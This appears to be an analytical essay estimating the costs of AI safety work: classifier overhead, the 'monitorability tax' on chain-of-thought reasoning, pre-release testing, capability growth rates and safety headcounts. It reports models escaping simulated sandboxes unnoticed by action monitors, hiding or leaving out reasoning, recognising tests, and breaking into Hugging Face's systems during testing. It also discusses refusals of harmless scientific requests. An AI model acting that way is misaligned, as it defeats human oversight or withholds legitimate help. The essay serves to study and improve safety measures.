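| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

Part of the saving came from a newer model and better engineering, which cut the exchange classifier's compute by about two-thirds, to 50 on the table's scale. The rest came from running the classifier on only the 5.5% of conversations that the probe passed to it, which would lower the figure from 50 to about 3, close to the measured 3.5.

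Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that extra compute fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and refusals of harmless requests from 0.38% to 0.05%. The compute claim fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. But it applies to Claude Opus 4 traffic, and the same classifiers would add proportionally more compute to a smaller model. The refusal claim exaggerates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the 2025 design themselves, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall to 0.05% is about a third, not the 87% implied by the 0.38% figure. The design that uses the least compute also refused slightly more often than the two before it.

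The gain in protection is less certain than the saving in compute. Testers found only one serious weakness in the final design, in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Still, nothing in the results suggests that Anthropic saved compute by weakening protection.

The table below shows these percentages as costs per million requests, which are easier to compare. The figures are based on an illustrative cost of one cent per request for the unguarded model.

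| Per million requests | 2025 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | $2,370 | about $100 |
| Refusals, as Anthropic's summary reports them | 3,800 | 500 |
| Refusals, as Cunningham and colleagues measured both | 730 | 500 |

If each refusal loses the developer one dollar of business, the 2025 design costs $3,100 per million requests on the more comparable figures, and the 2026 design costs $600. Compute makes up about three-quarters of the first total but only about a sixth of the second, so further savings have to come mainly from refusing fewer harmless requests.

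An average of 500 refusals per million requests also doesn't show how the refusals are distributed among users. If chemists and biologists send 1% of requests and receive all the refusals, one in 20 of their requests is refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### What the percentages leave out

An overhead figure covers the compute that a finished safeguard uses, but not the work of building it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final design, close to a year's work for one person. Testing for the 2025 project had taken an estimated 4,700 hours, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a successful attack.

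Labour of this kind is a fixed cost, so the cost per request falls as a developer serves more requests. If the 29 authors each spent half a year on the project, at $500,000 a year including overheads, their labour would cost about $7 million. Spread over 10 billion requests, that adds $725 per million requests, seven times the compute cost in the table, but over 100 billion it adds only $73. A small developer would therefore pay a higher tax per request than a large one for the same protection, unless it could copy the published method cheaply.

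The overhead also excludes lost customers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a reply to critics in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists strong biological safeguards among the safety measures that were "very costly to us commercially". Adding about 1% to compute would hardly be very costly, so Amodei probably meant mainly the loss of scientists who take their business elsewhere because the safeguards block their work. He was defending Anthropic's record and had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

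Developers incur no overhead for protections they don't attempt. Anthropic's figures cover weapons that could kill on a large scale, but not the overhead of filtering cyberattacks or fraud equally carefully. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), reports that the time government testers needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. It adds that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies. A company could therefore report a lower overhead than Anthropic's simply because its safeguards were weaker.

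### The price of readable reasoning

Developers also rely on a second model, the monitor, to check a reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, for signs of deception or cheating. If the reasoning model would have written those steps anyway, the developer pays only to run the monitor. The cost rises when the developer has to choose a less efficient model so that the monitor has written steps to check.

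OpenAI measured this trade-off in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), using 13 evaluations of monitorability, which it defined as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. In some evaluations, researchers changed the model's situation, such as by adding a hint to a question, and checked whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. Monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

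To study how model size and reasoning length affect monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. All had the same later training in mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI ran each at several lengths of reasoning. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This is likely because a larger model does more internal work for each token it writes, so it can leave more of its thinking out of the text.

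OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both extra inference compute and lost capability. Suppose a large model scores 70 with one unit of compute per answer, and a small model needs three units to match it. Using the small model then takes 200% more inference compute. But the large model might score 74 with three units, so the tax can also be measured as a loss of 4 points with the same compute. OpenAI found the loss of capability small. The extra compute could matter more to a developer that wants to run a model as cheaply as possible.

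OpenAI's results cover one run of each model, and one model differed noticeably from the others. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. OpenAI did not count the time users spend waiting for a small model to finish a long chain of thought, which could be the largest drawback in a product that has to respond quickly.

Follow-up questions may give a monitor more reasoning to read for less compute. OpenAI asked models about their own answers, for example whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the reply. Monitoring improved, especially when the original reasoning was short, though OpenAI described these results as preliminary. A developer can ask follow-ups only about suspicious answers. If 2% of answers need one, and each follow-up uses as much compute as the original answer, inference compute rises by 2%.

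A developer might also give up an algorithmic change that would make a model more capable because it would make the model's reasoning illegible, a possibility raised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This part of the tax is very hard to measure, because nobody can test a model that was never built.

### Whether this tax rises with capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported in December 2026 that models' reasoning and actions are both becoming less informative to monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several of the properties that make monitoring work have weakened. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some weakened faster than AISI had expected. In May, AISI's *Loss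 of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had forecast that the foundations of oversight would erode unless someone intervened.

The clearest change is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them show any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about six. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could therefore miss a much longer piece of reasoning than before.

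Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In tests OpenAI published in March 2026, 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their chain of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. AISI found that recent models could more often leave out specified content, though they still struggled over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly instructed the models to do this, so the result does not show how often they hide anything in ordinary use.

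Monitoring a model's actions does not fully replace monitoring its reasoning. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

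Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, help to explain the trend. They studied two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling the reasoning that does appear. Models reasoned better without writing when their pretrained versions predicted text more accurately (had lower perplexity). Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

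This makes it harder to keep the tax low, because the purpose of pretraining is to predict text more accurately. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and calls on every frontier developer to publish its own figures. If a single design choice had caused the decline in monitorability, a developer could avoid it and lose only the benefits of that choice. Some observers suspected a design in which GPT-6 Astra passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes each token. According to the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denies that this design caused the decline and attributes the decline to greater capability. The essay objects that OpenAI did not consider changes in the pretraining data, which may now contain many descriptions of developers monitoring their models.

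None of this work measures how the alignment tax of keeping reasoning readable changes over time. It does show the same monitoring method catching less, which implies a rising tax for a fixed level of protection. Suppose a developer refused to deploy any model that could solve a problem worth more than about six minutes of work without writing out its reasoning. All the earlier models that AISI tested would have passed, so the rule would have imposed no tax. It would now exclude GPT-6 Astra, and the tax would be the difference in usefulness between Astra and the best model that still passed.

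Better methods could bring the price down again, as they did for classifiers. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They use mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning R reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning then lets a reader predict which it is with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. The reward doesn't need human labels. It also doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn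 to hide things from it.

The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and also in models they had not altered. If it works on frontier models, making their reasoning readable would mainly require an additional stage of training. The experiments do not show that it would keep working on a model that can do a task that takes a student 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning.

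Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is giving up efficiency to keep its models' reasoning readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that companies should publish, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. A developer that gives up this efficiency has little protection against rivals that do not.

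### Testing before release

Pre-release testing can take days or months, depending on who does it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with capped usage. If an evaluation has 200 tasks that each take the model 10 hours, and the cap allows 10 at once, a single pass takes more than eight days. A tester with one week could not finish it, let alone repeat it to see how much the results vary.

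Broader reviews take longer. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR (2026) examined a version dated 11 February and a revision dated 3 March, and published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had a four-week assessment window. A developer that released a model every three months and waited four weeks for such a review would lose almost a third of each model's time as its newest product. It could keep working on the next model during the review, so the delay would reduce its sales more than it slowed its progress.

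Good tests are becoming more expensive to build because models score so highly on the old ones. Axios describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would require $1 million to $2 million for the information alone. That is a lot of money for an independent evaluator, though little compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

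Testing can also cause harm. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers therefore have to pay for secure testing environments as well as for the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests, long before its release. If so, developers need to start testing earlier and will have to pay to test versions of the model that they never sell.

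Test results are less informative when models recognise that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test that 凤凰网科技 describes. Whether it could tell tests from real work depends on how often it had the same thought in ordinary tasks. If it did so in 90% of them, the thought would be almost no evidence of a test, but if it did so in 5%, the thought would raise the odds of a test about 19-fold. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor, which is further evidence that awareness changes what models reveal. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can give a test away. Removing such clues takes skilled work, and testers may have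 to repeat it as models learn to notice smaller ones.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's latest Risk Report suggests how much testing may still be missing. The 186-page report claimed that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

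A model's limited capabilities provide protection at no cost to the developer, but that protection is lost as the model improves. If METR is right, Anthropic's spending on safeguards and tests up to July 2026 accounted for only part of its models' apparent safety. Keeping the risk equally low with a more capable model would then cost more, even if every existing safeguard stayed as cheap as the 2026 classifiers.

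## Measurements of how fast frontier capability is growing

METR judged that limited capability is much of what keeps today's models safe. If so, that protection weakens as fast as models improve. Researchers estimate the speed of improvement from three measures, each with its own unit: the compute developers buy, the length of the tasks models can finish, and models' combined scores across many tests.

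### Compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, infers much of the growth in developers' compute from their spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has roughly quadrupled each year, which means doubling about every six months. OpenAI's has tripled each year, doubling about every seven and a half months.

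Compute grows faster than spending if chips become better value. If a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, quadrupling spending in a year would buy 5.2 times the compute. Spending also covers the compute used to answer customers' requests, which does little to improve the next model. Even within research and development (R&D), the training run that produces a named model is only the last step. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, list the earlier steps as experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that the developer never releases.

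Growth this fast may not last. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand faster than the world's chip supply because other companies still hold much of it. Once the leading developers use a much larger share, their growth will depend more on how quickly the industry can produce chips.

### The length of tasks

METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and treats the time people needed as the difficulty of each task. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t is

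P(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, since P(h) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1). A model therefore can't reliably complete tasks as long as its horizon. With h = 12 hours and b = 1, it would succeed at 50% of 12-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 92% of one-hour tasks.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That is eightfold growth a year, up from about 3.3-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the recent rate at tenfold a year but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. The estimated rate depends on which models are compared. Anthropic cites its own Claude Opus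 3, with a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 12 hours a year after that. These figures imply growth of about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR was running out of hard enough tasks. In November, it responded with a test that has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did much worse on tasks that nobody could check automatically. When METR asked models to design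 new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Such an error would leave the doubling time unchanged because it scales all the horizons by the same factor.

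The difference between test tasks and real work may be a much larger source of error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons that METR's trend would predict with data developers have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam derived the predictions from models' scores on a general index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Even so, a gap this large suggests that tasks with clean instructions and automatic checks are a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

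### A broad index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

Epoch AI then looks for the values that best fit all the scores together. Because old and new models share some benchmarks, it can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model at 150 would score 50%, one at 165 would score 82% and one at 180 would score 95%. Each step is 15 points on the index, but the second adds far less to the score.

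The index has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores the same, so it makes no sense to call a model at 160 twice as capable as one at 80. A researcher can compare slopes, in points per year, but cannot give a doubling time.

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) put the AECI's recent trend at about 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier slope, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

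| Measure | Recent growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | 6 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| METR's time horizon | about 8 times | about 4 months |
| Anthropic's capability index | about 29 points | none |

In the table, task length doubled one and a half times for each doubling of compute, but better algorithms and data also contributed. A developer that bought twice as many chips and changed nothing else would probably gain much less. A doubled horizon also doesn't imply twice as much safety work. Going from four minutes to eight may require no new precautions, while going from eight hours to 16 could cause a monitor that had worked well to fail. None of these measures tracks safety work directly, so they can show that the required pace is rising but not how many more people or chips it requires.

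### What developers report from inside

Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, which could speed up all of these trends. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It also reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

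Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes five hours of a ten-hour project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project still takes about 5.6 hours, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as productive. In a July note on Anthropic's figures, METR (2026) adds that some of the new code may contribute nothing to research, for example because people enjoy making things with AI.

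The poll's fourfold figure is just as hard to take literally. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, it would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one with no AI, in which technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely.

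Tests with a fixed goal give firmer evidence of progress on narrower work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had another copy of Claude decide whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the share rose to 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the 64% is not evidence that the model has better judgement than its researchers.

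OpenAI published its own figures in September and November. The September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

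OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up to a post with the same main title, estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference. Because users choose which tasks to give the agents, the rise from 23% to 46% understates progress if they moved on to harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned which tasks to avoid. The success rate can also double only once more, to 92%, before it nears its maximum.

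More use of AI does not always produce more research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). But Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off, and takes this as evidence against a large speed-up at Anthropic, whose models are not far ahead of OpenAI's. Researchers may instead be running better experiments or lack the compute for more. OpenAI had warned in September that compute could become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappeared.

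### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside group METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

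METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, whose slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier slope (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

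Unreleased models matter a lot to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the internal models are included. dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

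With every developer's models included, METR's estimate falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a third, that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's slope on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. New models should help to settle this, because a one-off benefit would leave the slope steady at its new level, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep making it steeper.

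Readers cannot check METR's conclusion and have to trust its judgement about most of what persuaded it, because Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said this information could accelerate other developers. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and roughly describe what Anthropic had removed, so its estimate is more credible than a company's own claim.

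The finding is also relevant to Anthropic's safety rules. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the compute used for experiments. Researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt:

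progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here means research work by people and AI together. If AI makes labour four times as productive and compute stays fixed, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Quadrupling R&D compute as well multiplies this by about 1.9 (4^0.45), making progress four times as fast. The formula also fits METR's July guess that overall progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, because 3.5^0.55 is almost 2.

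Taking logarithms helps divide the credit because it turns the multiplication into a sum, so the order of the two steps doesn't matter. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithm of the gain and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with the other 20% still unexplained. For a twofold acceleration, AI multiplied progress by about 1.36, R&D compute by 1.28 and everything else by 1.15.

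The split assumes that compute grew as much as AI's boost to labour. Tadepalli's reason is that a sensible developer would make it do so. In this model, one more unit of compute adds progress of

0.45 × (labour ÷ compute)^0.55

A developer should keep buying compute until the extra progress from one more unit is worth only what that unit costs. If each unit costs the same however many the developer buys, and the value of progress doesn't change, the ratio of labour to compute has to return to its old level, so four times the labour calls for four times the compute.

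The assumption that compute has a constant price is the weak point, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A developer has to buy extra chips in a tight market or divert them from training and paying customers, and each addition may cost more than the last. The table shows what the model implies when AI quadruples labour and the price of an extra unit of compute rises with every doubling of compute.

| Price of the next unit after each doubling of compute | Increase in R&D compute | Increase in progress | AI's share of the gain |
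|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 times | 4.0 times | 55% |
| 1.46 times as high | 2 times | 2.9 times | 71% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 81% |
| No more compute at any price | none | 2.1 times | 100% |

For AI to earn about 80% of the joint gain, the price would have to rise about two and a half times with every doubling, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown, which suggests that they have not yet faced such a steep rise in price, though they could as their share of the supply grows.

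Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending does not prove Tadepalli right either. Its compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier pace. Only R&D compute growing faster than its old trend could explain an acceleration, and total spending doesn't isolate R&D compute because it also includes the chips that serve customers.

The two estimates also answer slightly different questions. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made experiments easier to run, METR could fairly credit AI with both the extra ideas and the extra compute, since neither would have appeared without it. Tadepalli's division is more useful to someone who wants to slow progress down. In this model, limiting R&D compute would reduce the gain from quadrupled labour from four times to 2.1 times, even if AI kept helping researchers as much as before.

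### What a faster pace does to the tax

When models improve faster, a safety review of the same length delays a larger capability gain for the developer. A four-week review, about as long as METR's pilot study of four developers, used to delay a gain of about 1.2 points on Anthropic's index. With the index rising 29 points a year, it delays 2.2 points. To keep the delayed gain at 1.2 points, testers would have to finish in about two weeks.

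The effect on sales can be larger. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. If a four-week delay pushed a company's whole revenue curve back by four weeks, its sales would be 9% lower at the 2024 rate, 11% lower at the 2025 rate and 15% lower at the early 2026 rate. These are upper limits because customers keep paying for the old model during the delay. The early 2026 rate is also based on only a few months of data. The loss does not accumulate across releases if the developer keeps building the next model during the review.

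The delay can build up if the developer also keeps the new model from its own researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much progress would be lost. In this pilot, people were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If all research were like that task, four weeks with the older model would produce what the newer one could in 2.2 weeks, and the developer would lose 1.8 weeks of progress with each generation. The true loss should be smaller, since Anthropic released other models between those two and much research is harder to speed up. By the same calculation, Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview would set research back by less than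 half a day.

Researchers can also work around a restriction. In August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the lost capacity. The restriction therefore slowed OpenAI's research less than one would expect from the 59% drop alone.

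If a generation means a fixed gain in capability, a faster pace also shortens the time between generations. The hypothetical developer with 100 safety staff, one generation a year and an accepted delay of three months can do 125 person-years of safety work on each generation. If the same gain took six months and the accepted delay stayed the same, it could do only 75, and would need about 167 staff to still do 125.

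## Counts of the people who work on AI safety

A faster pace requires more safety staff. Whether developers can find them depends on how many people already work on AI safety, how fast that number is growing and how long newcomers take to become useful.

### A count of the field

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety, at 68 active organisations. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. Another 489 FTEs did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, at 45 organisations. His estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

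An exponential curve fitted to the technical FTE figures for 2010 to 2025 grows by 21% a year. At that rate the technical workforce doubles about every 3.6 years, whereas METR's time horizons have recently doubled in about four months. If the growth continued, there would be about 790 technical FTEs at the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026 to check this against.

The figures for individual organisations are rough estimates. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their staff pages and published work, and guessed how many people worked on safety. Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18, while the list had 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked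 on relevant topics. Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

The count also covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do similar work without the label. This could be a large omission. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) found that only 150 of its 954 safety papers from 2026 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. Paper counts are only a rough guide to staff numbers, because an academic may write one safety paper and return to other topics. Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised the estimates for past years between the two counts, and suggested from this pattern that the true number of technical FTEs was 50% to 100% above the new total, or between 930 and 1,240.

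The estimated growth rate of 21% a year is more likely to be too low than too high. For simplicity, McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 staff in every year since it was founded, so the data show 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as early as 2010. The 21% therefore reflects the founding of new organisations and misses hiring by existing ones. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals instead gives about 27% a year for technical staff, although the 2025 count covered more organisations. Even at 27%, the number of technical staff would take almost three years to double.

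### Safety staff inside the developers

McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These figures surprised some readers, one of whom thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40.

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) gave a much higher count, though Olson still thought that the people who work on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

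Olson's figure for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's. Six months of hiring cannot explain the gap, so the two must have counted different jobs. Mentat points out that Olson did not define a safety role, and that alignment research, adversarial testing, policy, and trust and safety are different kinds of work. McAleese tried to count only people who worked full-time on technical safety research. On that definition, less than 1% of the four developers' staff work on safety. The safety share would also be higher than 3.4% if measured against research staff alone, because the 11,000 employees include people in sales, legal work and administration. If a third of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, there would be about one safety employee for every ten of them.

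AI developers could publish their own counts of safety staff, but have mostly chosen not to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed AI companies for its assessment of them, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and asked each roughly how many technical staff worked in each of its safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported a team of at least 10 people working on immediate product safety.

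### Growth compared with capability research

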